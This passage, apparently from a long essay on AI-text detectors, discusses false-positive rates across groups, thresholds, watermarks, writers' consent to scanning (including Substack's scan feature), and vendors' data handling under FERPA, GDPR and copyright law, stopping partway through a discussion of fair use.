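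According to the report, this reduced false positives across several kinds of writing, including email, which the developers had kept out of training. The result comes from the vendor, but the low rates that outsiders later measured for Pangram make it plausible. It requires a large and varied collection of human writing, which may still omit writing by the people most at risk.

Smirnov found that reducing errors for one group could increase them for another. At a threshold that caught 90% of text from new models, adding formal essays to the training data cut the share of formal essays flagged from 68% to 42%, while adding only learners' essays raised that share to 72%. A more aggressive correction cut the rate for formal essays to 14%, but the rate for learners' essays rose to as much as 80%. A developer therefore has to check every group after each change.

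Raising the threshold is simpler and can have a large effect. In RAID benchmark figures that Li and Wan reproduce, GLTR, a detector based on word ranks, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.05% at 0.95. Another detector, LLMDet, still flagged 75.3% at 0.95, so a threshold that works for one detector may not work for another. Raising the threshold also lowers the detection rate.

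Raising the threshold does not equalize the groups' relative risks. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average half a standard deviation higher. A threshold that falsely flags 5% of the lower-scoring group flags about 12.6% of the other, while one that flags 0.1% of the lower-scoring group flags about 0.5% of the other. The gap shrinks from 7.6 percentage points to 0.4, but the higher-scoring group's risk rises from 2.5 times the other group's to nearly 5 times. Far fewer people face false accusations at the higher threshold, but a larger share of them come from the higher-scoring group.

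### Separate thresholds for groups or kinds of text

A deployer could give each group its own threshold. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) does this for faked images of faces, choosing the thresholds that maximize accuracy for the worst-served group. The method requires knowing each person's group, both when setting the thresholds and when using them. A school would have to record each writer's first language, or perhaps race or disability, and pass it to the software. Writers might also lie about their group if another group's threshold were more lenient.

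The same paper offers a version without group labels. It sorts images into clusters by their features and sets a threshold for each cluster. A text detector could in principle cluster essays by style, but a student's threshold would then depend on a category that would be hard to explain to her.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of text are less intrusive because they require no information about the author. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) used a single threshold, meant to flag 5% of human passages, on a mixture of sources. For passages of 50 tokens, a detector based on average log-probability flagged 13.2% of human text from Wikipedia and 0.8% from news articles. A threshold for each source would correct this imbalance. A university could similarly set separate thresholds for lab reports and personal essays.

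Each threshold needs its own sample of human writing. In Janga and Zhan's method, the deployer compares a new text with m human texts of a similar length and calculates

p = (1 + number of human texts with an equal or higher score) / (m + 1)

To flag 1% of human texts, the deployer flags those with p of 0.01 or less. With 1,000 samples, a text is flagged only if at most nine samples score at least as high as it does. With fewer than 99 samples, p can never be that low and the method flags nothing. The guarantee covers only the mixture of writers in the sample, so the method can still flag more than 1% of human texts from a group with unusual writing.

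Researchers who need only totals can also adjust for uneven error rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates false-positive rates separately by language, type of site and text length, then uses them to adjust its estimates of how much of the web is machine-written. This can correct a comparison between groups of pages, but it does not help an accused writer because it does not identify which individual flags are wrong.

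### Declining to judge short texts

Short texts are harder to judge because the detector has fewer words to average. Janga and Zhan calculate that if the typical score for human writing is the same at every length, a threshold that gives an FPR of 1% at one length will give 5% on texts half as long and 12% on texts a quarter as long. Tests on real text partly confirmed this. With thresholds set for an FPR of 5% on 200-token passages, Binoculars flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages. The log-probability detector flagged only 1.0%, because short human passages were less predictable to the model, but it also caught hardly any machine text.

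Setting a threshold for each length brought the average FPR back to 5% for every detector, but detection remained poor. Binoculars, the best of the three, caught 10.5% of 10-token machine passages and 59.1% of 200-token ones. Janga and Zhan therefore propose that a detector return "insufficient evidence" at any length where its detection rate is too low. None of the three detectors reached 80% detection at any length tested, so they would have given no verdicts if that were the minimum. Two hundred tokens is only about 150 words, so these results are weak evidence about full essays.

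Chambers and Kelley note that most detectors already recommend a minimum text length. A school that sets long essays can easily follow this rule, but a platform that followed it could not judge most comments. The rule also removes only errors caused by chance. If a writer's usual style puts her average score above the threshold, a longer text makes a false flag more likely.

### Watermarks

A watermarked model favours words selected with a secret key, and the detector checks for those words instead of comparing human and machine styles. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) warns that ordinary detectors may put non-native speakers and people who use writing tools at particular risk, and proposes a watermark that makes false positives improbable "regardless of the writing patterns of any given human". Because the key selects words without regard to style, formal or simple prose should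 contain no higher a share of them than other prose. Very repetitive text needs special handling, because repeated phrases produce repeated matches.

Watermarking is the only remedy here that removes the main cause of uneven errors, but it works only when the model's maker has added a watermark. Students can use a model without one, and anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer may be able to switch the watermark off. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which a small paraphrasing program greatly reduced the detection of watermarked text, and later work in which detection recovered when enough text was available.

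Equal false-positive rates would not guarantee equal treatment, because a text that a model has only edited can carry a watermark. A watermark check could flag a second-language student who wrote an essay herself and had a watermarking model correct the English, but pass one who had the whole essay written by a model that doesn't watermark its output. The check would make no technical error in either case, so the school would still need to ask how each student used AI.

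## Consent to being scanned

Scanning a person's writing without their consent could wrong them even if the detector never made a mistake. Consent matters because it can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, as when a patient agrees to surgery. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this effect "moral magic". *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an abstract in which the privacy scholar Daniel Solove uses her phrase to explain why consent plays such a large part in privacy law.

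### What valid consent requires

Consent has this effect only under certain conditions. The writer must know that someone will scan her text, which detector they will use, and what may follow from the result. Refusing must not put her at too great a disadvantage, and she must be able to withdraw her consent later. Her consent covers only the purpose she agreed to, so permission to check an essay for plagiarism does not extend to checking it for AI. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, sets similar conditions, although it also allows organizations to process personal data on grounds other than consent.

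Solove describes two ways of obtaining consent. In the United States, a company usually posts a notice and treats people as agreeing if they keep using its service or don't opt out. The GDPR requires people to agree through a positive act. Solove argues that both approaches fail, and on TeachPrivacy he adds that new technologies make meaningful consent even harder. Someone who let a platform analyse her posts in 2021 could hardly have foreseen that software would later estimate whether a machine wrote them.

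Many writers learn about a scan only from its result, as Ostovitz did when her teacher sent the screenshot and McGraw did when a prospective client turned her down. Some deployers announce scans in advance. According to Contently's *AI Detection*, a 2024 help page, the company's publishing platform automatically sends finished stories to an outside provider, and a result above 50% triggers an email. But a writer who isn't told which provider will check her work cannot look up the detector's error rate. A child may not understand an error rate, and an author whose work is already public may never hear of the scan.

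Real choice is the condition of consent that fails most often. A student who must submit an essay to pass a required course cannot refuse the scan, so her signature on a consent form shows only that she complied. She would have a choice if the school also offered a supervised essay or an oral exam of similar difficulty, and if teachers did not hold it against students who took that option. A job applicant can apply elsewhere, but that helps less as more employers scan applications, and very little if the applicant urgently needs work. Parents usually consent on a child's behalf, but they cannot easily refuse either when the child has to attend the school. An author can decline to publish, although a professional would lose her income by doing so.

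The purpose of a scan is easier to get right. A school can promise to use scores only to start a conversation and never to pass them on to a college. An employer hiring a ghostwriter has an obvious reason to ask who wrote the sample, but one hiring for a warehouse job has much less reason to scan a cover letter. An applicant who agreed to have her letter read has not agreed to have her honesty tested. Published authors have usually agreed only to have people read their work.

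Withdrawing consent can stop future scans and may lead to the deletion of stored copies, but it cannot make a teacher or employer forget a score. If a child objects at 16 to scans her parents approved when she was 11, her objection affects only what happens from then on. Similarly, an author who deletes an essay cannot take back screenshots that other people already have.

In schools and in hiring, consent rarely justifies the scan. A school that wants to scan compulsory work should say so and defend the practice on other grounds. A consent form that nobody can refuse makes matters worse, because the school can later cite it as permission. Publishers can come closer to getting real consent. World History Encyclopedia states that it accepts only human-written articles and has announced that it checks submissions with Pangram. A writer who objects can probably offer the article elsewhere without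 losing much.

### Substack's scan button

On 21 July 2026 Substack, a newsletter platform, began letting readers scan other people's writing there with an AI-text detector. Its chief executive, Chris Best, announced the feature in a post called *Against Claudefishing*. "Claudefishing" is his word for drawing readers into writing with no human thought behind it. According to terms quoted by Racket News, a newsletter on the platform, readers can scan posts, comments, replies and notes (Substack's short social posts) if the text is longer than 100 words and appeared on or after launch day. Substack pays Pangram to do the analysis, according to writers who looked into the arrangement, and shows the result only to the person who requested it.

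On the web, a reader opens the menu on a post, selects "scan for AI text" and gets a percentage (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*). Nothing stops the reader from sharing a screenshot of the result. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that the tools do not affect how readers discover posts and that Substack does not intend them to penalize AI-assisted writing (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*).

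Substack lets writers run Pangram on their own drafts, report and remove scans they believe are mistaken, and write a "How I make this" statement, which readers see when they scan. Writers can also disable scanning one post at a time. At first they had to scan a post before they could disable scanning on it, but after complaints Substack removed that requirement within days. Hybrid Horizons, citing Substack's help page, reports that readers see "AI detection unavailable" when a writer disables scanning.

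One day before the launch, Substack changed its contract with writers, the *Publisher Agreement*. Under the agreement, writers license Substack to submit their content to AI detectors. If a result affects how readers see the content, for instance through a label, Substack must give the writer a chance to dispute it. The agreement forbids the outside tools from keeping the text or using it for anything else. Writers who keep using Substack after receiving notice of new terms are treated as having accepted them, and those who reject the terms can no longer use Substack.

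This is the notice-based consent that Solove criticizes, and it only partly meets the four conditions. The contract tells writers about the scanning, but it was changed only a day before the feature appeared. Leaving is expensive for writers with paying subscribers, because they are responsible for any refunds they owe if they stop publishing. The stated purposes include identifying AI-assisted content, which covers the scan but doesn't limit what a reader may do with the percentage. Someone who only comments is not a "Creator" under this agreement, yet readers can scan her comments too.

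The option to disable scanning helps writers more than the contract does, because they can refuse scanning and stay on the platform. But haverin complains in *This is the Line* that writers must change the setting on every post because there is no switch for a whole newsletter. By early August, Substack was reportedly honouring requests to withdraw consent under data-protection laws, which would help writers who knew they could ask.

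### What writers object to, and what readers gain

Smiley makes the fullest consent-based objection in *Why I won’t be using Pangram AI scoring*. She had already opted her newsletters out of AI training, partly to protect the people she interviews, but any reader could now send those interviews to an AI company by pressing a button. She wrote that having to scan a post before disabling scans was "not informed consent". When Substack dropped that requirement, she welcomed the change as a start but pointed out that it did not yet extend to comments. Her worry that Pangram would train on the text is harder to support, because Substack's contract and public statements both rule out some such uses. Her point about interview guests still holds, since they never chose any of the settings.

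Other writers worry less about being scanned than about how people will use the score. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, told her followers that one false accusation could damage a reputation almost irreversibly. Hybrid Horizons, whose author openly uses AI, objects even if the detector is accurate. A score describes how someone produced the wording, but readers will take it as a measure of honesty. It may be all that strangers know about a newcomer writing in a second language, who can't point to years of work in reply as an established writer can.

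Some evidence suggests that this fear is reasonable. Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter, describes an experiment by Haoran Chu and colleagues in which 644 Americans read invented college applications. When participants believed that AI had written an application, they rated the applicant lower on competence, sociability, morality and likely success. The experiment suggests that believing a text is AI-written readily changes how people judge the writer. It does not show how much weight people would give a detector's score, because participants formed their beliefs without one.

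It is unclear how many writers share these objections. helmur's *I Analyzed 693 Comments on Substack's AI Detection Post* found that the 20 most-liked comments under Substack's follow-up were all critical, and estimated that 8% to 10% of commenters were supportive. helmur used AI to read and classify most of the comments. The thread also attracted people annoyed by the follow-up, as helmur acknowledges, so these figures are weak evidence of what Substack's writers as a whole think.

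Best argues that newsletter subscribers spend money and attention on a person, and may feel cheated if they discover that a chatbot wrote what they read. Substack does not ban AI writing, he said in *Substack Is Detecting AI Writing* (2026), a CNN interview, but "people should have the information and be able to decide for themselves". He also thinks honest writers benefit. According to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026), he argues that constant doubt about what is real threatens the livelihoods of all writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully.

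The problem he describes is real. Twelve days before the launch, Pangram published a scan of just over a million social posts and classified 21.9% of those on Substack as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pangram sells AI detection, and the figure includes writers who only had help, but even half that share would give readers reason to wonder whether a person wrote what they are reading. Although Substack also has a commercial motive for the policy, since human voices help it sell subscriptions, that doesn't weaken the argument for it.

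A voluntary "How I make this" statement gives readers better information than a detector's percentage when the writer is truthful. It can explain, for example, that she wrote a draft in Dutch and had AI translate it. But writers can lie in these statements, and the best reason for adding a scan is that it gives readers some way to check. Readers also want to know whether anyone took real care over a piece, and Substack concedes that the tool can't detect this, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*.

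### Scans by outsiders

Substack at least has a contract with its writers, but much published work is scanned by people who have no relationship with the author. In August 2026 the news site Semafor ran Pangram on a month of guest columns in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 columns as AI and another 40 as partly AI, according to the findings reproduced in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). GPTZero has also scanned leading newsletters.

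Semafor named some of the authors. The billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller had already confirmed that he used AI for his *Journal* column, and compared it to using a calculator. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, said his *Post* column came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check grammar. The *Post* had then edited it several times. Pangram scored the column 100% AI. The *Post* requires guest writers to confirm that they did not create or manipulate their submissions with AI. A former government official whose *Times* essay Pangram flagged did not respond to Semafor.

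Semafor's totals are more reliable than its verdicts on individuals. At Pangram's advertised false-positive rate, the chance of even one false flag among 310 human-written columns is only about 3%. But the results of Epoch AI's test on established authors were consistent with a rate as high as 0.6%, which would mean about two false flags. Two errors would matter a great deal to the people wrongly named, but would barely change the conclusion that most guest columns are still human-written.

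Individual readers can also scan writing with Pangram's *AI Detector Chrome Extension*, which lets them highlight text on any website and check it. AI Directory reports that a newer version labels posts automatically as the user scrolls through sites including Reddit, LinkedIn and Substack. Readers can therefore still scan a Substack writer's posts after the writer disables the platform's button.

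Publishing a text clearly permits many kinds of analysis. Critics don't ask before they count an author's clichés or compare her novel with an earlier one, and literary criticism would be impossible if they had to. Running software on a public essay is hard to distinguish from that kind of analysis.

Yet publishing a text does not give others permission to announce anything they can infer about its author. Suppose a program could estimate from someone's columns whether she was developing dementia. It would use only public words, but few people would think that by publishing them she had agreed to a public diagnosis. How she wrote a column is less private than her health and more relevant to her readers, so the case for disclosing it is stronger, but disclosure still needs to be justified. Anyone who publishes a verdict about a named author should have good evidence, a reason why readers need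 to know, and her response if she will give one. Semafor's scan served an evident public interest, since two of the three newspapers restricted AI use by guest writers, and Semafor sought comment from at least some of those it named.

Some authors try to refuse in advance. Regarding Dew's *Statement on AI Training and Data Processing* withholds consent to AI training and to any automated profiling unrelated to running the newsletter. A notice like this cannot bind every reader by itself. If it could, authors could also forbid bad reviews. But nobody who has read the notice can claim that the author agreed by staying silent.

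### Whether scanning without consent wrongs the writer

The objection that runs through these cases can be set out as an argument:

1. A scan produces a claim about how the writer worked, which she has not chosen to reveal.
2. Making such a claim about someone and judging her by it wrongs her, unless she has validly consented or there is another good enough reason.
3. Most writers have not validly consented.
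4. In most cases there is no other good enough reason.
5. So most scanning wrongs the writer, even when the result is correct.

The third premise is the safest, because the consent of students and applicants is so weak. The second is less secure. An editor who privately concludes that a chatbot wrote a submission makes the same judgement as a detector, and it would be strange to say she needed permission. Defenders of the premise can answer that a detector makes it easy to judge everyone this way, and that a number looks more authoritative than a hunch. Both points are fair, but they are mainly objections to scans that have consequences. A reader who scans an essay out of curiosity and tells nobody does the writer little or no wrong.

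Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. One reply is that checking whether people follow a rule doesn't require their consent. Ticket inspectors and exam supervisors, for example, don't need permission from the people they check. This seems right where the rule is legitimate, the writer knew about it, and the check tests whether she broke it. The argument supports World History Encyclopedia's scans and, in principle, a school's. It can't support Substack's, because Substack has no rule against AI writing. Even where there is a rule, a flag may show only that AI polished the wording, which the rule might allow.

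For Substack, the better reply is that readers have a claim not to be deceived. Someone who pays for a columnist's thoughts and gets a chatbot's output has lost something, and the columnist can hardly claim a right to hide it. But a writer deceives readers only if she leads them to believe something false, so one who says plainly that she drafts with AI deceives no one. A writer who doesn't mention AI is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what readers are entitled to assume, and Substack itself describes norms about AI disclosure as unsettled. This argument for scanning is therefore strongest when the writer has claimed, or the publication has promised, that she works without AI.

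Another objection to requiring consent is that the people with most to hide would refuse, just as drunk drivers would decline breath tests if they could. This is decisive against an unconditional opt-out where there is a rule to enforce, because a school that let any student refuse both a scan and every alternative would have given up checking. The objection is weaker on Substack, where the aim is to inform readers and a determined reader can use the browser extension anyway.

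The argument from consent succeeds against much current practice, but not against all scanning. An employer that secretly scans applications, has stated no rule on AI, and rejects people based on the result has neither the applicants' consent nor a rule to enforce. Its interest in honest applications might justify asking candidates how they wrote them, but it doesn't justify testing them in secret and giving them no chance to respond to the result.

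### Opting out as a sign of guilt

An opt-out protects writers only if they can use it without seeming to admit they used AI. Some people on Substack doubt that they can. A commenter quoted by helmur said that disabling the scan looks like an admission, and Late to the Future's *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken* compares the notice "AI detection unavailable" to a lawyer announcing that his client will plead the Fifth.

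Whether readers can infer AI use from disabled scanning depends on who opts out. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 posts, and scanning is disabled on 30% of those and 10% of the rest. Scanning is then disabled on 60 AI-written posts and 80 human-written ones, so AI wrote about 43% of these posts, compared with 20% of all posts. That justifies more suspicion, but not the conclusion that the writer probably used AI. If both kinds of writer opted out equally often, the notice that scanning is disabled would carry no information about whether AI wrote the post.

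The inference can also reinforce itself. Once readers treat the notice as suspicious, human writers who object only mildly to scanning will leave it on to avoid suspicion. If human writers' opt-out rate fell from 10% to 5% and the other rate stayed the same, 60% of the posts with scanning disabled would be machine-written. Readers would then have better grounds for suspicion than before, although no writer had become less honest. The people still opting out for good reasons would include those who fear a false flag because of how they write, and they would face the suspicion they were trying to avoid.

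Smiley urges writers to disable scanning on everything they publish, whether or not they use AI, until opting out is as normal as not smoking in restaurants. She isn't worried that her own readers will misunderstand, because she has published her AI policy and her reasons. Many other writers have similar motives. By her account, about a third of the members of one writers' community had already opted out of AI training, which has nothing to do with concealing how they write. If enough of them also disabled scanning, readers could infer almost nothing from the notice.

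Substack could reduce the stigma by offering one setting for a whole newsletter, since a writer who disables the feature on every post reveals less than one who disables it on a single essay. It could also replace the bare notice with the writer's explanation. The writer haverin has used the statement box to tell readers that he disabled the feature because he values their judgement over an algorithm's. Hiding the opt-out altogether would be difficult, because a reader who presses the button has to see something, and falsely reporting a technical fault would be deceptive.

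Schools and employers have more control than Substack over what people infer from a refusal to be scanned, because they decide what follows from it. If a school offers an oral exam to students who do not want a scan, it can offer the exam to everyone and tell teachers not to treat choosing it as evidence of AI use. Some teachers will still wonder why a student took the exam, but this is less of a risk if the school also assigns some students to it at random, since teachers then can't tell who asked for it.

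## What happens to the text: privacy and ownership

A student can agree to have her essay scanned and still object to what happens to it afterwards. Most commercial detectors run on the vendor's computers, so the teacher has to send the vendor a copy. The vendor's terms then determine how long the vendor keeps that copy and whether it may use the copy to train its software.

### From the teacher's browser to the vendor's server

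When a teacher pastes a student's essay into GPTZero's website, the browser sends the whole text, including the student's name if it is in the heading, along with technical details such as the teacher's IP address. According to GPTZero's *Are you storing data from API calls?*, the company stores text submitted this way and uses it in aggregate to improve its service. GPTZero does not explain there whether this includes training the detector.

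The essay may also reach other companies. GPTZero's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists 14 outside AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that process users' input for its AI products. But GPTZero (2025) promises on a help page not to disclose submitted text to third parties. The company may not count contractors working on its instructions as third parties, although its privacy policy calls them that. A teacher cannot tell from these documents which companies, if any, will receive a particular essay.

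GPTZero promises to keep personal information for no more than three months after a user closes their account. When the account belongs to a teacher, a student's essay could stay on the server long after the student graduates. The teacher can ask for earlier deletion, but a student who doesn't know about the scan has no reason to request it.

If a school's software sends the same essay through GPTZero's API, a direct connection between programs, the company does not store the text by default or use it to improve its products.

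### Personal accounts and institutional contracts

Other vendors also treat text differently depending on who sends it. The table below draws on GPTZero's terms, Originality.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2026), Copyleaks' *Privacy Statement* (2025), the post *Pangram's Commitment to Data Privacy* by Pangram's Emi (2025), and Turnitin's privacy policy (2026). The entry on Turnitin's training comes from Turnitin's *5A* (2025), a contract clause posted by the University of Ottawa, and other customers may have different terms.

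| Vendor | Text from a personal account | Text from an institution | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Stored and used in aggregate to improve the service | Not stored by default if sent through the API | Within three months of the account closing |
| Originality.ai | Trains its models unless the user opts out | Not used to train general-purpose models | On request, but providers' copies may last longer |
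| Copyleaks | Trains its models unless the user opts out | Trains its models unless the institution opts out | On request, or within 90 days of an institution's contract ending |
| Pangram | Never used for training | Never used for training | On request, or within 30 days of the account closing |
| Turnitin | Usually sold to institutions | May train the detector if the institution has switched it on and has no private repository | Students must ask through their institution |

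The protections for schools often depend on a contract. Originality.ai defines "Student Data" as data it handles under an official agreement with an institution, so an essay that a teacher scans on a personal subscription is covered only by the ordinary terms. The institutional terms are also unclear about AI training. One passage rules out using Student Data for it, while another rules this out only if the customer has opted out. A school would need its contract to specify which rule applies.

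Copyleaks lets institutions, but not individual students, opt out of training. Turnitin's clause also gives the choice to the institution, and forbids Turnitin to pass papers to other AI companies to train their models. Turnitin separately keeps a repository of student papers for plagiarism checks. According to Gradescope's *Privacy Policy*, each institution decides whether its papers go into the repository and whether students may opt out.

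Emi makes the strictest promise about training, but Pangram still keeps submitted text so users can see their past scans. When a school connects Pangram to its learning-management system, the software that handles assignments, the company also stores data linking each submission to a student, according to Pangram's *Data Privacy*.

These descriptions come from the companies themselves. GPTZero, Pangram and Turnitin all cite SOC 2 audits, in which outsiders examine a company's security controls, but a student has no practical way to check whether a vendor trained on her essay.

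Terms can also change when a company changes hands. Superhuman, which agreed to buy GPTZero, trains on text from individual Grammarly accounts by default, according to its *Product Improvement and Training Control*. That default won't necessarily apply to essays submitted to GPTZero. GPTZero promises on its student-privacy page that if its ownership changes, existing contracts will still protect the data and it will notify institutional customers, but a teacher with a personal account has no such contract.

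Students who scan their own homework to avoid accusations, as Ostovitz does, usually accept the terms for individuals. GPTZero's policy requires a parent or guardian to consent for users under 18, so a 17-year-old who pastes in an essay without that consent is breaking the terms.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, which she calls contextual integrity. The norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is sent. A doctor can send a patient's test results to a specialist without violating the patient's privacy, but not to the patient's employer.

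Langara College in Canada repeats a stricter version, in which nobody may reveal information outside the context where it originated. Under Nissenbaum's account, however, a flow of information that breaks established norms can be acceptable, though it needs justification: it must serve the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. Schools have a legitimate purpose in checking that students did their own work, so the theory does not rule out detectors.

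A student who writes about her cancer treatment for an English class expects her teacher to read the essay, and perhaps to speak to a counsellor if it is worrying. If the school sends it to a vendor that returns a score and deletes the text, the essay has a new recipient but still serves the purpose she wrote it for. If the vendor keeps it to improve a commercial product, her account of her illness serves a purpose unrelated to her education. This breaks the norm under which she shared the essay, even if no employee reads it. The teacher could avoid the problem by discussing the essay with her instead of scanning it.

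The norms are stricter for a manuscript under peer review. Editors share unpublished manuscripts with reviewers on the condition that they stay confidential. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a detector breaks that condition even if the vendor handles the text well, because the reviewer has no authority to share it with anyone else. An editor has more justification for using a detector if the journal has a contract with the vendor and has told authors that it screens submissions.

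Copyleaks' Shared Data Hub compares new submissions with text from other users who have allowed their scans into the database, and it shows matching passages. If a reviewer's scan had added a manuscript to the hub, the author's later submission to another journal could produce a plagiarism match. Someone without the manuscript could not use the hub to read the whole paper.

A job applicant expects an employer's hiring staff to read her letter and its software to store it. The letter may mention a divorce or a sick parent to explain a gap in her career. A contracted detector that reports only to the employer departs less from what she expects than one that keeps the letter for training or shares the score with other employers. Copyleaks makes its users responsible for informing the people whose information they submit and for obtaining any consent the law requires.

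One difficulty with this definition is that norms change. If every school scanned essays and let vendors keep them, students might come to expect it. Nissenbaum's answer is to ask whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. Storing essays to build a better product does little for the students who wrote them. The strongest argument for storing them is that a better detector might reduce false accusations against later students, but a vendor could try to build one with writing from volunteers.

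### Why removing the name may not be enough

A teacher might delete a student's name before scanning an essay, but the contents can still identify the student. Suppose that in a school of 2,000 students, 1 in 200 has had cancer and 1 in 50 moved from abroad this year. If the two facts are independent, both would apply to an average of only 0.2 students, so a student who mentions both is probably the only one.

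The teacher's account may also help identify the student by revealing the school, and the date may point to one class. Even if the student's name is deleted, someone with signed samples of their writing could try authorship attribution, though this might not work well on one short essay.

The US student-records law partly addresses this problem. Its regulations, published online in the government's eCFR, treat details as identifying information if they would let a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, identify the student "with reasonable certainty". An unnamed essay on the causes of the First World War would normally not meet this definition, but the cancer essay might.

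### What US student-records law forbids

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally requires schools and universities that receive federal education funds to get written consent before disclosing identifiable information from a student's education records. A parent gives this consent until the student turns 18 or enters higher education, after which the student gives it.

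An essay is an education record if it directly relates to a student and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it. According to *Turnitin*, a Michigan State University memo by Estry, Gift and colleagues (2007), a paper becomes a record after a teacher or other school official has collected it, so an essay that exists only on the student's laptop is not yet a record.

It therefore matters who uploads the essay and when. Counsel at Stockton University advised that professors may require students to submit papers to a plagiarism service before handing them in. A professor who uploads a paper after receiving it needs a written waiver, according to the university's *Using Turnitin and Other Plagiarism Services*. *Using plagiarism service does not violate students' rights* (2008) reports that the federal office then administering FERPA also accepted compulsory uploads before papers were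 handed in. The distinction does little to protect the student's privacy, since the vendor receives the same text either way.

The office had also stated in the Michigan State memo that a college could not make students waive their FERPA rights and accept wholesale disclosure of identifiable records to such a service. The two positions are compatible only because a paper the student hasn't handed in is not yet a record the college can disclose.

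Schools can also share records without consent under the "school official" exception. The U.S. Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) wrote outside contractors into the regulations, with effect from January 2009. Older warnings about plagiarism software, including the 2007 memo, therefore do not reflect the current rule. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* gives four conditions:

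1. The vendor performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
2. The school directly controls how the vendor uses and maintains the records.
3. The vendor uses identifiable information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it, and follows the limits on passing it on.
4. The vendor meets the criteria for school officials in the school's annual notice of FERPA rights.

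Schools usually establish control through a contract. In a standard agreement from the Student Data Privacy Consortium (2025), the vendor accepts the district's direct control over its use of student data, and the data remain the district's property. The third condition makes it hard for a vendor to justify training its general product on identifiable essays, because the school disclosed them for checking. Vendors have more freedom with text that no longer identifies anyone.

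Emi writes that Pangram "is a 'School Official' under FERPA", but whether a company has that status depends on its arrangement with each school. The U.S. Department of Education also says in its slides that there is no official FERPA seal of approval.

GPTZero's claim to comply is also weak. On its student-privacy page, GPTZero says it complies because it does not store student "educational records", but the same page describes coursework as the main thing it collects. A submitted essay can be an education record whatever the vendor calls it.

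Many universities warn that pasting student work into a detector violates FERPA. Whether it does depends on the circumstances:

| What happens | Likely result under FERPA |
|---|---|
| A teacher pastes an identifiable, handed-in essay into a personal account without consent | Violation |
| A teacher scans the same essay under a contract that meets the four conditions | Allowed |
| A teacher scans an essay after removing everything that identifies the student | Allowed |
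| A student uploads her own essay before handing it in | The school has disclosed nothing |

AACRAO's *Ask Professor FERPA*, an advice column from the registrars' association, supports the third row and suggests replacing the student's name with a code that only the institution can trace to them. The column objects to services that keep identifiable papers for their own purposes.

Free tools with standard online terms are harder to judge. PTAC (2016), the U.S. Department of Education's privacy advice centre, warned that clicking to accept such terms "may lead to violations", depending on their content. A school could in principle accept terms that gave it enough control, but an individual teacher may have no authority to accept them for it. The department includes this issue among the questions it tells schools to ask about free software.

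A student can complain to the U.S. Department of Education about a violation, but she cannot sue the school under FERPA. The Supreme Court ruled out such lawsuits in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002).

### What European data-protection law requires

The GDPR governs personal data in schools and many other settings. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. The school that decides to scan an essay is a "controller", and a vendor that acts only on the school's instructions is a "processor". Turnitin describes itself as a processor. Copyleaks accepts that it may become a controller when it uses institutions' text for its own purposes, such as training its models. As a controller, it would need its own legal justification for that use.

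The GDPR calls this justification a lawful basis and recognises six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests that the person's own rights do not override. A state school would most naturally rely on its public task of teaching and assessing students. A publisher or private employer would more often rely on legitimate interests and have to show that scanning was necessary and that its interest outweighed the writer's.

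Consent is a poor legal basis for processing data where the controller has power over the person, because the GDPR requires people to give consent freely. HCR Law's *The role of AI checkers in schools* (2025) advises UK schools, which follow a similar law, to obtain informed consent and explain how they use data. The advice to explain is sound, but relying on consent for compulsory coursework is risky. If a student withdrew consent, the school would have to stop scanning that student's work unless it had another legal basis.

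The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. To process these, a controller needs a lawful basis and a further condition, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. The essay about cancer contains health data, so a school that automatically scans every assignment may process such data without having checked whether the law allows it. The school could reduce this risk by not scanning personal and reflective assignments.

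GPTZero states that it does not process sensitive information, but it cannot guarantee this because users can paste in any text. Turnitin more realistically acknowledges that student submissions may contain sensitive information.

Under the GDPR, a person can demand that the organization controlling her data delete it if the organization no longer needs the data, if she withdraws the consent it relied on, or if it processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions cover legal duties, public-interest tasks and legal claims, so a student accused of misconduct may be unable to make the school delete the evidence. Other companies may also hold copies. Originality.ai sends text to OpenAI for some features, and OpenAI may keep it in logs for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases. If a vendor has already trained a model on an essay, deleting the stored copy does not undo the training.

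### Who owns the essay

Students usually own the copyright in their essays. GPTZero tells users that they keep ownership of the text they submit, but a teacher who submits a student's essay never owned it. Owning the copyright doesn't prevent every use, because the law allows some copying without permission.

The closest American precedent is *A.V. v. iParadigms*, decided in 2009 by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Four high-school students in Virginia and Arizona sued the company that then owned Turnitin for archiving their papers, which they had marked with objections to the archiving. The court held that the archiving was fair use, a defence that turns on four factors:

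- **Purpose:** Turnitin was a commercial service, but it used the papers to detect plagiarism, which is a different purpose from the one the students had in writing them.
- **Nature of the work:** The papers were creative, but Turnitin was not exploiting their creative content.
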